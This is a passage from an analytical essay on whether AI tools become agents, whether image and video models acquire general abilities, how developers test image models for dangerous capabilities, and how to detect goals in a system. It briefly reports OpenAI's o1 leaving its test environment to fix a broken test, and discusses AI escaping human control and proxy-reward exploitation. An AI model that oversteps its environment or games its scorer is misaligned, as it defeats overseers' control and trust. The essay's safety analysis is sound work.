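Here $D$ is a fixed set of data, $A$ is a possible action, and $\hat{P}$ is the program's estimate of how well that action would do on some measure, such as the length of a drive. A tool displays $A^*$ and explains it, whereas an agent carries it out. Karnofsky reasoned that if programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. Rather than a narrow tool, he had in mind one with general intelligence, as Bengio and colleagues later did with Scientist AI.

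One objection was that a good tool would need to gather data, which is already a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that the tool could treat its existing data as fixed and print a recommendation whenever more data would help. Once people had seen that these recommendations were sound, they could let the tool act on some of them without review. He meant this as reassurance, but it also describes how a tool could gradually gain autonomy with its users' consent.

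Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied the same year that most software acts without human approval. A car adjusts its fuel mix and a trading program places orders within microseconds, because consulting a human would not be worth it. He also doubted that displaying a plan is a harmless last step. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, nobody can tell by reading the sequence whether the protein will fold as predicted, so whoever approves it has to trust the tool's prediction.

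Pictures are easier to approve, since the organiser of a bake sale can see in seconds whether a poster is right, although CycleGAN's hidden photographs show that looking doesn't reveal everything. *Tools want to become agents* makes a related argument that a tool AI asked for the best plan may well recommend using itself as an agent, since it is among its owner's most powerful resources. That argument doesn't apply to a plain image generator, because nobody asks it for a plan.

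### Gwern's economic argument

The independent writer Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, makes the fullest case that AI tools will lose out to AI agents. He argues that someone who asks for directions wants to arrive, and someone who pays for stock tips wants to make money. An AI that only advises leaves a person to act on the advice, and as the AI improves, that person becomes the slowest part of the process.

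Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the limit. If the AI takes over a share $p$ of the original working time and does it $s$ times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If drawing a poster by hand takes 180 minutes, and choosing, checking and posting it takes another 20, then drawing is a fraction $p = 0.9$ of the job. A generator that draws the poster in ten seconds makes the whole job nearly ten times faster. Even an instant generator could not make it more than ten times faster, but software that also chose and posted the poster could.

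People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with help from programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later, players mostly picked among the programs' suggestions, and Gwern writes that from about 2007 human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. His commercial example is YouTube, which switched from predicting the next video a person would watch to also weighing the later effects of each recommendation. The lead researcher called the change the site's largest single launch improvement in two years.

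Gwern concedes that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents. So his economic premises establish a steady pressure toward agents, but how widely agents are adopted depends on how strong those obstacles are.

### Gwern's learning argument

His more original claim is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. A system learns much more from some examples than from others, and some problems benefit more from extra computation. A system that can choose its examples and its computations should therefore learn more from the same amount of data and computation. Choosing is a kind of action, and reinforcement learning is the natural way to train a system to choose well.

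A program can need far fewer examples if it chooses them itself. For example, a program might have to find the brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which people start to call a photograph overexposed, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. If it receives randomly chosen photographs with people's verdicts, it needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ of them. If it can choose which photograph to ask about, it can halve the remaining range each time by testing the middle, so it needs only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. For an error of 0.001, that is about 10 photographs instead of roughly 1,000. Gwern cites gains of this size for toy problems. He also points to the Go program AlphaGo, which reached professional level by imitating human games and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

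He adds what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always decline to act, so everything a tool can do is also open to an agent:

$$\Pi_{\text{tool}} \subset \Pi_{\text{agent}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{agent}}} J(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{tool}}} J(\pi)$$

Each $\Pi$ is a set of possible policies and $J$ is the average score, as in the definition of reward hacking. The inequality is correct but weak, because it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while developers get whatever policy their training finds. Gwern requires that the agent have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and he acknowledges that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. A higher $J$ also doesn't mean a better result if $J$ is a proxy, since a system with more options has more ways to exploit the scorer.

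A bigger problem is that Gwern uses the word "action" very broadly. His examples range from a robot moving its arm to a network choosing which part of its input to weigh most heavily. The latter mechanism, called attention, is one he credits with improving image generation, among other things. By that standard many image generators already take actions, but choosing which pixels matter gives a network no control over anything outside the picture. The examples are good evidence that capable systems contain many learned choices, but they give much less reason to think that those choices must extend to email and bank accounts.

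Language models have since acquired much of their ability by predicting a fixed collection of text, without choosing what to read, though Gwern thought this kind of training would fall behind. He notes in a later addition that GPT-3, trained in this way, could imitate agents surprisingly well because so much of the text was people writing about their own plans and decisions. Captioned photographs contain far fewer records of people making decisions, so an image generator has less of this behaviour to imitate. Developers then trained language models further to complete tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contends that training for effectiveness itself makes systems more driven. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which left its test environment to repair a broken test.

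### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) proposes that AI could become generally capable without anyone building a general agent. He calls the result Comprehensive AI Services. A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document, with bounded resources. Rohin Shah's (2019) summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes the core idea as studying how AI develops instead of assuming a superintelligent agent at the end.

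Drexler argues that people value AI for particular tasks, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single task requires every ability. Meeting a general demand for AI requires a way to develop new services, and this development can itself become a service as AI does more of AI research. Together, the services could cover any task a general agent could perform. Customers would then have little reason to build an agent with open-ended goals, which would be riskier and harder to make.

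Drexler uses translation to show that a system can have broad knowledge without broad ambitions. A translation system works better if it has knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task still begins with one text and ends with another. Training that rewards both quality and efficiency will strip out computation that doesn't help with translating, so he writes that such components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Similarly, an image generator makes better posters if it has learned how shadows fall or what a village hall looks like, but its task still ends when the poster is finished.

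This also answers much of the learning argument, because the gains Gwern describes from choosing data and designing networks arise mainly during development, which Drexler keeps separate from the finished product. One system might select photographs for training and another might test network designs, while the generator they produce only sets pixel values. This answer fails for products that have to learn by acting in the world after release. It also moves some of the danger to the development systems, which could themselves be powerful agents.

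Drexler writes that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that connected services could develop agent-like behaviour nobody intended. Later writers took up this concern under the name "patchwork AGI". He also thinks people will probably build general agents unless someone actively prevents it, and that services would make them easier to build. His position partly supports the view that narrow systems don't last, because he expects people to combine them extensively, but he denies that the combination has to become a single agent.

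### Where the arguments collide

| | Gwern | Drexler |
|---|---|---|
| What customers pay for | Results in the world | Particular services |
| Effect of stronger optimisation | Favours systems that control more of their surroundings | Removes whatever the task doesn't need |
| Human review | Competition squeezes it out | Likely to go where speed decides, much less so for strategic choices |
| Source of general ability | Systems that choose their own data, computations and actions | Many services, including some that build new ones |

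The disagreement about optimisation depends largely on what developers measure. If they score a generator on its pictures, for example by whether software can read the text in them or how much people are predicted to like them, efficient training won't favour abilities that don't improve the pictures. But if the pictures advertise a bake sale and the score is the number of people who come, anything that increases attendance can raise it, including fake reviews. YouTube made this kind of change to what it measured, and by Gwern's account the change was successful.

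A product can come to be optimised for its effect on users even if its developers never decide to build an agent. Gwern argues that Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, is a "secret agent". Drivers change the traffic by following its directions, and he assumes that Google constantly tests variations on its users and keeps those that increase usage. An image app run in the same way could end up with whatever style brings people back most often. Each picture would still come from a single request, but the company's testing would steadily push the app towards more return visits.

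### Ngo's reply to Drexler

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo agrees that services will probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system, but he doubts that they can keep up with unified agents after that. He argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe, and that weak services are hard to combine into anything competitive.

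He argues in part that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his reply, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he can't see how an idea-understanding service would pass that impression to an essay-writing service. He objects to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each module does and how the modules communicate, though he doesn't object to modules themselves. His reason is that networks trained as a whole have often beaten designs that people divided up by hand. Drexler answers that such training is powerful within a bounded task, and that developers can still build broad abilities by combining well-focused ones.

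OpenAI's image products offer a small test. With DALL·E 3, the chat model wrote a prompt and a separate model drew from it. If $h$ is the conversation, $m$ the prompt and $y$ the picture, and the image model sees only $m$, then a standard theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, gives

$$I(h;\,y) \le I(h;\,m)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The picture can't reflect more of the conversation than the prompt carried. If the organiser had uploaded a photograph of last year's stall, a sentence about a striped awning would lose most of it. Native image generation removes this bottleneck, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both built image generators on general models, as Ngo would expect. But the developers changed much else at the same time, and they could also have widened the connection by passing the photograph along with the prompt. So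 the change shows where two large companies saw an advantage, without measuring how much of the improvement came from the merger.

Ngo also expects merging services to be useful because many of them need the same abilities. A network that understands language, objects and space can use that understanding for captions, posters and floor plans, and may be able to do a new task without retraining. This is a reason to combine many abilities in one network, but whether to let that network act is a separate decision.

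Ngo's argument about the overseer is more directly relevant to control. The overseer has to choose which services to use for an unfamiliar task, give them instructions and notice when the plan is failing. This requires broad knowledge of the world and may take a long time, so the overseer is hard to keep bounded. If it has goals of its own, it can use every service to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether the divided version could compete.

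People might also remove themselves from the system. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategy or on another AI's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep the executive, and its owners may tell the combined system to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. Drexler has written that competition gives weak reasons to hand over strategic decisions, because the stakes are high and speed matters less. Other critics replied that people would still want an agent that simply makes its owner money, or gains power before rivals can react, however good the available services were.

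### Alexander's objection to two kinds of AI

The blogger Scott Alexander (2021), in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, calls the distinction between narrow and general AI "a spook", an abstraction that people mistake for something real. He allows that the two words may be useful, but thinks that anyone who takes them for a real division will end up confused. He was answering a reader who had written that algorithms lack the components needed to become a general superintelligence.

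Alexander distinguishes a learning algorithm from the algorithm it produces. A formula that scores prisoners for parole can't play chess at all. But AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. It couldn't learn to design rockets, because it needed a game it could play against itself. Alexander thinks there is no useful answer to whether that algorithm is narrow or general. He expects learning algorithms to gradually cover more, from board games to skills such as writing and art, then whole careers, and finally the pursuit of long-term goals in the world.

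Alexander notes that OpenAI's programs could write, compose and draw because developers had pointed a similar "blob of learning-ability" at different collections of data. But a shared method doesn't give one trained network the abilities of another, and RFdiffusion, which designs proteins, can't draw pictures. Given his objection, it isn't safe to assume that developers will find it hard to widen a system. But he gives no reason to think that a finished image generator will widen on its own, and he suspects that steady progress is most likely to stall at motivation and attention.

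### The pressures on a picture-maker

Human checking is the part of picture-making where Gwern's economics apply most clearly. Suppose that 30% of a generator's posters are acceptable. If it makes eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one is acceptable is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^8 \approx 94\%$$

A person can look through all eight, but a reliable program could check them faster and return only a good one. The next improvement is for the program to plan the layout before drawing, look up the date of the sale, and spend more attempts on difficult prompts than on easy ones. Some products already have a reasoning mode of this kind.

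The checker brings back the problem of proxy rewards. If it passes every good poster and also one bad poster in ten, and the software returns the first poster that passes, the share of returned posters that are bad is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 19\%$$

That is far better than 70%, so the developer will probably ship it, and the remaining failures will be the ones the checker can't detect. The loop now resembles an agent's, since the software observes a result and decides what to do next. But it can still only draw again, and a limit of eight attempts would stop the loop. A tool can therefore plan, search and check its work while having almost no power over the world.

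The pressure is stronger in advertising, where the customer wants sales. A program could publish twenty versions of an advertisement, measure the clicks, and generate more pictures like those that got the most. This program is an agent with a goal outside the picture. But the image generator inside it may be the same model that made the bake-sale poster, because the rest of the program does all the measuring and choosing.

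Other pressures would keep the generator as a component. Many customers want the picture itself, and an author choosing a book cover is partly paying for the chance to choose, so Gwern's comparison with a driver who only wants to arrive doesn't fit her. Drexler lists human oversight of design work as a source of value, and illustration seems a good example. Cost also matters. Eight attempts take about eight times as much computing as one, and a company that sharpens a million holiday photographs gains nothing from a model that can also discuss them. An agent that occasionally needs a picture can get one from a cheap specialized model.

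### What each side should expect to see

| Evidence | If Gwern and Ngo are right | If Drexler is right |
|---|---|---|
| Separate image models | Lose most uses to merged systems, including simple ones | Remain common as cheap components |
| Planning and checking | Work best inside one network trained as a whole | Work as well in separate modules that people can test |
| What developers train on | Increasingly clicks, sales and other results | Mostly the picture and its match to the request |
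| Human approval | Disappears even where mistakes are costly | Disappears for quick, cheap decisions and survives for important ones |

Alexander's position also implies that image systems should gain related skills gradually, without a narrow model suddenly becoming general. A sharp jump after long stagnation would be evidence against it.

An experiment could test the dispute between Ngo and Drexler by comparing a single network that plans, draws and checks with a set of separately trained modules whose interfaces people can read. Both designs would get the same data and computing power. For pictures, Ngo's case for integration would fail if the modules matched the single network on long and unfamiliar jobs, and Drexler's case for separate modules would fail if they fell further behind as the jobs grew harder. Popular products alone can't settle the dispute, because a user who asks for a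 poster may not be able to tell whether one network or five produced it.

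## Whether image and video models acquire general abilities

The dispute over whether narrow systems will last and the case for worrying only about agents both depend partly on what image and video models can already do besides making pictures. If image generators became competent in many domains, they would meet one of the three requirements for escaping human control, and their safety would depend on lacking the other two, goals and the means to act.

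An image or video model could learn general abilities from pictures and video, much as language models learned to translate by predicting text. It could also inherit them from a language model that developers used as the starting point, as they do for native image generation. The difference matters when checking a new model for dangerous abilities. Tests of the language model should reveal inherited abilities, so testers should find few new ones in the image model. But abilities learned from pictures and video could appear in a stand-alone image generator that has been tested only for offensive pictures.

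"General" also has two senses here. A model may be general within vision, able to trace outlines, judge distances and remove a lamp post from a photograph, or it may be general across domains such as biology, programming and persuasion. It would need the second kind of generality in a struggle with its human operators.

### What Veo 3 does without special training

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) argue for the first route in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. "Zero-shot" means that a model attempts a task from an instruction alone, with no extra training for it. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, tested the company's own video generator, Veo. They gave it a picture to use as the first frame and a sentence describing what should happen next, and it returned an eight-second video. To have Veo find the edges in a photograph, they asked for every edge to turn into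 a black outline while the objects faded away. To have it solve a maze, they asked for a red circle to slide along the white path and stop on a green one.

Researchers made 18,384 videos in all. They ran Veo 3 twelve times on each of 62 tasks and judged the results by eye. Some of these tasks test perception, such as sharpening a blurred photograph. Others test knowledge of how the world works, such as which objects float or would fit into a backpack, and others involve changing a scene or solving a puzzle. Veo 3 succeeded in at least some attempts at a wide range of the tasks. Of the perception tasks, only removing noise resembles what diffusion training teaches directly.

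Wiedemer and colleagues treat any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability. That is a generous standard. If a random video would pass for a solution one time in twenty, twelve attempts would include at least one lucky success 46% of the time. The seven tasks that they measured more strictly are better evidence, and four of them have clear numbers:

| Task | Veo 3, best of ten attempts | Comparison |
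|---|---|---|
| Tracing edges | 0.77 | 0.90 for the best specialised program |
| Marking out each object | 0.74 | 0.73 for Nano Banana, Google's image model |
| Lining up all the animals in a picture | 93% | About chance for Veo 2 |
| Solving a 5×5 maze | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |

The second row uses intersection over union, a standard measure of how well a marked area matches the true one:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

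Here $A$ is the set of pixels the model marked and $B$ is the set that belongs to the object. If a cupcake covers 1,000 pixels and the model marks 1,000 pixels, 850 of them correctly, the overlap is 850 pixels and the combined area is 1,150, which gives a score of 0.74. Veo 3 reached that score only on easy photographs with one to three large objects, and only when the team picked the best frame of each video. Veo tends to keep animating a scene after finishing the task, so the last frame is often worse than an earlier one.

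Counting the best of ten attempts also makes the maze result look better. If all mazes are equally hard and the attempts are independent, Veo 3's 78% chance of at least one success in ten means only about a 14% chance in a single attempt. If some mazes are easier than others, the average for a single attempt is higher, though no more than 78%. Even on the lowest estimate, the progress between versions announced about five months apart is striking, because one attempt by Veo 3 would succeed about as often as ten attempts by Veo 2.

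Veo may have had some training for these tasks. Nobody gave it a set of mazes with solutions, but a large collection of web video probably includes people solving mazes, drawing outlines and sorting things into rows. One of the study's findings suggests that common practices in such video affect performance. Veo 3 marked out objects better when the prompt asked for a green background than for a white one (0.74 against 0.66), and Wiedemer and colleagues suspect this is because film-makers often use green screens. The wording of the prompt mattered even more in a test that asked Veo to complete a symmetrical pattern. The success rate on a single attempt differed between the best and worst prompts by 40 percentage points for recognisable shapes and by 64 for random patterns. A tester who tries only one wording could therefore greatly underestimate a model's ability.

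The team expects video models to replace most specialised vision programs once they are cheap and reliable enough. Each attempt to trace the edges in one photograph currently produces an eight-second video, which is 192 frames at 24 frames a second, and ten attempts produce 1,920. For now, the expense of generating so many frames supports Drexler's expectation that cheap, focused components will survive.

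### The language model in front of Veo

Wiedemer and colleagues used Veo through a service in which a language model rewrites each prompt before the video model receives it. They treat the two models as a single system and concede that the rewriter probably solved some of the tasks. They give Sudoku as an example, since a language model could work out the missing digits and Veo would only have to draw them.

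To check whether the rewriter explained their main results, they gave the pictures to a language model alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It could not reliably solve the mazes, symmetry patterns or robot navigation tasks. If the rewriter is no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, it can't have been solving these puzzles and putting the answers in the prompt. But the check covers only three kinds of task out of dozens, and the rewriter could still have helped without knowing the answers, for example by turning a terse instruction into a precise description of a moving circle.

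The maze results are better evidence that Veo itself, rather than the rewriter, can solve the puzzles. Given the mazes as text, a form that suits a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Veo 3 on small mazes but worse on 9×9 ones. The improvement from Veo 2 to Veo 3 also supports this, provided that both versions used a similar rewriter. Running Veo 3 without the rewriter would be a more direct test than either comparison.

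Switching it off still would not remove language from the experiment, because video generators learn from captioned clips. A caption such as "a mouse finds its way out of a maze" helps the network learn which pixels belong together and why a person might care about them. Learning "from pictures and video" therefore includes learning from a good deal of human description. These descriptions concern what is in the frame, whereas a language model has also learned from text about tax, viruses and computer networks.

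Wiedemer and colleagues compare Veo's frames to the written steps with which language models reason, calling the process "chain-of-frames". The comparison fits the look of a maze clip, where a circle advances from square to square, but it may be misleading about how the model works. Diffusion video models commonly remove noise from all the frames of a clip together, so the first frame isn't finished before work on the last one begins. Such a model could work out the whole path at once and then show a circle following it. That would still be an impressive way to solve a maze, but it is less like the agent's loop, in which each step responds to the result of the one before.

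### Retraining an image generator to analyse pictures

Veo 3 fell short of the best specialised programs. In a later Google study, *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) found that a little further training could close much of that gap. They started from Gemini 3 Pro Image, popularly called Nano Banana Pro, and named the result Vision Banana.

Their method has the model analyse a picture by generating another picture. Someone might ask it to colour every skateboard pure yellow. An ordinary program then collects the pixels close to that yellow, which show where the model located the skateboards. For distances, the model uses a colour scale that a program can convert back into metres. The team mixed examples of such tasks into Nano Banana Pro's original training data at what they call a very low ratio, and left out the training data of the tests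 they later used. Vision Banana kept its ability to make and edit pictures. Human raters preferred its new images to Nano Banana Pro's 53.5% of the time, and its edits 47.8% of the time.

On four tests of marking out objects, the best scores compare as follows. All are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Vision Banana | Best rival not trained on the test's own data | Best model trained on that data |
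|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 69.9 | 65.2 | 84.2 |
| Separate objects (SA-Co/Gold) | 47.5, with a second Gemini model | 24.6 | 61.2 |
| Objects picked out by a phrase (RefCOCOg) | 73.8 | 73.4 | 83.8 |
| Objects that take reasoning to identify (ReasonSeg) | 79.3, with a second Gemini model | 77.0 | 65.0 |

Gabeur and colleagues compare Vision Banana mainly with the middle group of rivals, and it beats them in every comparison. Models trained on the same kind of data as the test still beat it in three cases out of four, each time by ten points or more. Both comparisons are fair, but they matter to different users. A company that only needs to find pedestrians in street photographs should still train a specialized model, while someone with an unusual request will probably do better with the general one.

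Vision Banana's largest lead, on SA-Co/Gold, is also the hardest to interpret. The score there is roughly the product of two others, one for deciding whether the requested object is in the picture at all and one for outlining it well:

| System | Is the object there? | Quality of outline | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5, a general language model | 0.29 | 46.1 | 13.0 |
| DINO-X | 0.38 | 55.2 | 21.3 |
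| OWLv2 | 0.57 | 42.0 | 24.6 |
| Vision Banana with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.84 | 56.0 | 47.5 |

Vision Banana outlines objects about as well as DINO-X, a specialised detector. Almost all of its lead over DINO-X comes from detecting when the object is absent, a yes-or-no question that the accompanying language model may have helped to answer. The ReasonSeg comparison is fairer because the rival system also used a language model, and Vision Banana leads by 2.3 points there.

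In two further tests, which involved recovering the three-dimensional shape of a scene from a single photograph, Vision Banana narrowly beat programs built for the purpose. Averaged over four collections of photographs, its distance estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the truth for 92.9% of pixels, compared with 91.8% for the specialised program Depth Anything 3. When estimating the direction each surface faces, it had an average error of 18.9 degrees, compared with 19.6 for the best specialised program.

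### Whether Vision Banana can tell the two routes apart

Gabeur and colleagues conclude that Nano Banana Pro already understood pictures from its training on image generation, and that the extra training only unlocked this understanding. It is plausible that the understanding was already there, because light training seldom creates an ability from nothing. But it doesn't follow that the understanding came from image generation, because Nano Banana Pro builds on Gemini 3 Pro, a general model that could interpret photographs before it was trained to generate them. Vision Banana may have learned to find the edges of a skateboard from generating images, or it may have inherited this ability from Gemini.

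The extra training is a third possible source of the skill. For the two-dimensional tasks, the team used web pictures labeled by another Google model, so some of the skill may have passed from that model to Vision Banana. The labels for three-dimensional shape came from computer-generated scenes. Even at a low ratio, the amount of extra data could still be large, because the training mixture of a leading image generator is enormous.

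An experiment could separate the two routes by training four models with the same design and the same later tuning. Two would start from a language model and two from scratch, and in each pair one would train on making pictures. The scores below are invented:

| | No training on making pictures | Training on making pictures |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 5 | 45 |
| From a language model | 30 | 75 |

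Writing $S_{LP}$ for the score, with $L$ and $P$ equal to 1 where the model had the language or the picture training and 0 where it did not, the two contributions are

$$S_{01}-S_{00} = 40 \qquad\text{and}\qquad S_{10}-S_{00} = 25$$

and the extra benefit of having both is $S_{11}-S_{10}-S_{01}+S_{00} = 5$. With these numbers, learning from pictures would be the more important route, and the two would help each other only slightly. Vision Banana supplies just the bottom right-hand score. A 75 in that cell would look the same if the figures of 45 and 30 were the other way round.

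Maze tests come closest to separating the effects of language, image and video training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that doesn't generate images, generally struggled with mazes presented as images. Wiedemer and colleagues found that Nano Banana, an image generator from the Gemini family, matched or beat the video model Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but failed completely on irregular ones, which Veo 3 could sometimes solve. Training on images or video therefore seems to add abilities that a language model lacks, and video may add some that still images don't. However, these are different models with different amounts of training, and no one has published maze results for a version of Veo trained without captions.

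The test of surface directions also suggests that if the skill didn't come from the tuning, it came from images. Reading about staircases is unlikely to teach a network the angle of every visible patch of a particular staircase, and a text prompt can't carry that information. But those images may have been the photographs that Gemini learned to interpret rather than the ones that Nano Banana Pro learned to make.

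### What developers test for

A company's choice of which abilities to test in an image model implies a view about where those abilities come from. OpenAI's March 2025 addendum says GPT-4o's image generation can "use everything it knows" because the feature is embedded deep in the language model. This describes the inheritance route, and it helps explain why OpenAI ran no Preparedness Framework tests beyond those for GPT-4o itself. If the image generator draws on the same knowledge as GPT-4o, the existing tests already cover that knowledge.

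They don't cover every use of that knowledge in pictures. A labelled diagram of equipment may help a beginner more than a paragraph would, and a model that has learned to refuse a written request may still draw the answer. A year later, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), testers wrote prompts for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances, including biological toxins. A biological weapons expert reviewed the results and found a limited number accurate enough that they might give a novice real help.

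OpenAI responded by applying the safeguards it would use for a model with High capability in biology, the lower of the framework's two danger levels. It wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images and used a second model to check every input and output against it. The review shows that dangerous information can reach a user as a picture, but not where that information came from. Images 2.0 has a thinking mode that can search the web, so a correct diagram might have come from the image model's own training, a language model or a web page. Turning accurate instructions into a working substance is also difficult, as the novices in the Active Site laboratory trial found.

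For the next version, OpenAI adapted its language-model tests. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, testers asked the model to draw a picture containing both its working and its final answer to a question about biology or cybersecurity. They graded only the answer, by the same criteria as for text. Neither of the two models in the release reached the High threshold in either field, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution.

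This is the most direct attempt so far to measure an image model's knowledge, but it has three weaknesses that would make the model look less capable than it is. Drawing words is harder than writing them, so a model may have the right answer but garble it. Showing its working may also help an image model less than a language model, which can use what it has already written as it continues. A generator that refines the whole image at once would draw the working and the answer together. Finally, Veo's success on one task changed by as much as 64 points with the wording of the prompt, so a poor result from a single format is weak evidence that an ability is absent.

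The results for the two versions also don't form a trend, because they come from different tests. The reviewer of Images 2.0 looked at pictures that testers had designed to be dangerous, while Images 2.5 was tested with an adapted examination. A model could fail that examination and still draw a diagram that helps someone cause harm.

| Image model | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o image generation (March 2025) | Relied on the tests of GPT-4o | Relied on the tests of GPT-4o |
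| Gemini 3 Pro Image (2025) | Relied on the assessment of Gemini 3 Pro | Relied on the assessment of Gemini 3 Pro |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) | Expert review; safeguards as if High | No test; ruled out by an argument about code |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 (September 2026) | Below High; same safeguards kept | Below High |

OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026, along with a further system card. According to OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, the card covers capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and the labelling of generated pictures. Arab48's *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026) reports that the card discusses a new danger created by this version's ability to make short animations, since a sequence may break the rules even when every frame is acceptable. OpenAI admits that such cases are hard to detect. On 3,077 prompts designed to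 provoke forbidden pictures, 1.72% of the results from one version of the model and 2.14% from the other were forbidden pictures that got past the safeguards. These figures concern the content of pictures, so they have little bearing on what the model knows.

### The argument about code

The Preparedness Framework has a third category, AI self-improvement, which covers systems that could speed up the development of AI. OpenAI has not tested image models for this. The card for Images 2.5 says this is because image models are "unable to create and execute code" in a way that would make self-improvement possible. Five months earlier, OpenAI had given the same reason for not testing for cybersecurity either. By September, it was testing for cybersecurity and using the argument only for self-improvement.

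The argument holds for running code, since a model that returns a grid of pixels can't do that. But an image model that can put legible text on a poster can also write out a short program, and text-recognition software can turn the picture back into text. The risk is small because this is an error-prone way to program, and anyone able to set it up could more easily use a language model.

New products also weaken the argument. Arab48 reports that the developer version of Images 2.6 can export drawings as SVG files. An SVG file contains written instructions for drawing lines and shapes instead of pixel values, and it can include small programs that a web browser will run. OpenAI could have the image model write these files itself, in which case it would be writing something close to code, or have a conventional program trace the finished picture, which would be much safer. The same release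 lets developers set how much planning goes into a picture separately from how detailed it is. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) mentions that the model is also available in Codex, the company's coding agent, which can run code so the image model doesn't need to.

### Which route the evidence supports

The evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that image and video models learn visual skills from pictures and video. Veo 3 solved larger mazes than a strong language model could, and much of what Vision Banana does well is difficult to put into words. The models more likely inherit their knowledge of the wider world from language models. Most image models that can draw a correct diagram of a laboratory procedure are built on language models or connected to them, and captions on ordinary photographs are a poor source of knowledge about toxicology. No study has shown a stand-alone video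 model answering questions on biology or cybersecurity well enough to worry its testers.

The two routes therefore lead to different kinds of generality. A video model that can trace edges, estimate depth and solve mazes has become general within vision, as Alexander would expect of a capable learning algorithm, but it is still far from competent at persuasion or programming. A native image generator already has those abilities because it is also a language model.

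Google's approach to Gemini 3 Pro Image covers abilities of the second kind well but leaves a gap for the first. An assessment of Gemini 3 Pro should reveal what information about pathogens the image model contains, but it wasn't designed to measure how accurately the image model can judge distances or pick out one person in a crowd. These skills have military and surveillance uses, so the gap mostly concerns misuse. It would also concern loss of control if a model trained only on video began to do well on tasks unrelated to seeing, such as planning a week's work or finding a flaw in a program. A developer could test for this by giving a stand-alone video model the kind of drawn examination that OpenAI gave Images 2.5, with the prompt rewriter switched off.

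## Whether an image generator can have goals of its own

A video model can solve mazes without having a goal, just as a pocket calculator can divide without having one. A system with a goal chooses its actions based on the consequences it expects. It would choose differently if it expected different consequences, and it would pursue the same outcome across varied situations.

### A test for a goal

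*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay where it is even if the pipe were wider and water flowed past it.

Their worked example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. There is cheese on the right-hand square with probability $q = 0.9$, and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips to the other side the rest of the time. If it goes right, its chance of cheese is

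$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

and if it goes left, 0.30. When someone moves the cheese so that $q = 0.1$, the two numbers trade places. A mouse that learns of the change and starts going left has passed the test, whereas one that keeps going right just had a habit of going right.

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would adapt its behavior when its actions had different effects. A thermostat alone doesn't qualify. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room gets cold. The thermostat together with its design process does qualify, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues consider the process of training a system by reward to be an agent, but generally not the finished network with its weights frozen.

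Frozen weights don't always settle whether a network can have goals. A coding agent's weights are frozen too, yet if an error message shows that a command now deletes files, the agent may pick another command, because training has taught it to use such information. So it makes sense to ask whether a trained network can get information about the consequences of its choices, and whether it changes those choices in response.

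The second half, steadiness, is harder to measure. MacDermott (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, formally measures it by assuming that a system is pursuing some outcome, working out how it would then behave, and checking how well this predicts what it does. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such measurement can be objective, and that looking for goals in this way means looking for objectives nobody has specified. This is a serious problem for scoring every system, but less of one for a comparison like the one with the mouse, in which the experimenter names one outcome, changes which action leads to it, and observes what happens.

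### A world the size of the canvas

A diffusion model generates an image over dozens of steps. If part of the image is damaged midway, later steps can often repair it, which looks rather like pursuing a goal.

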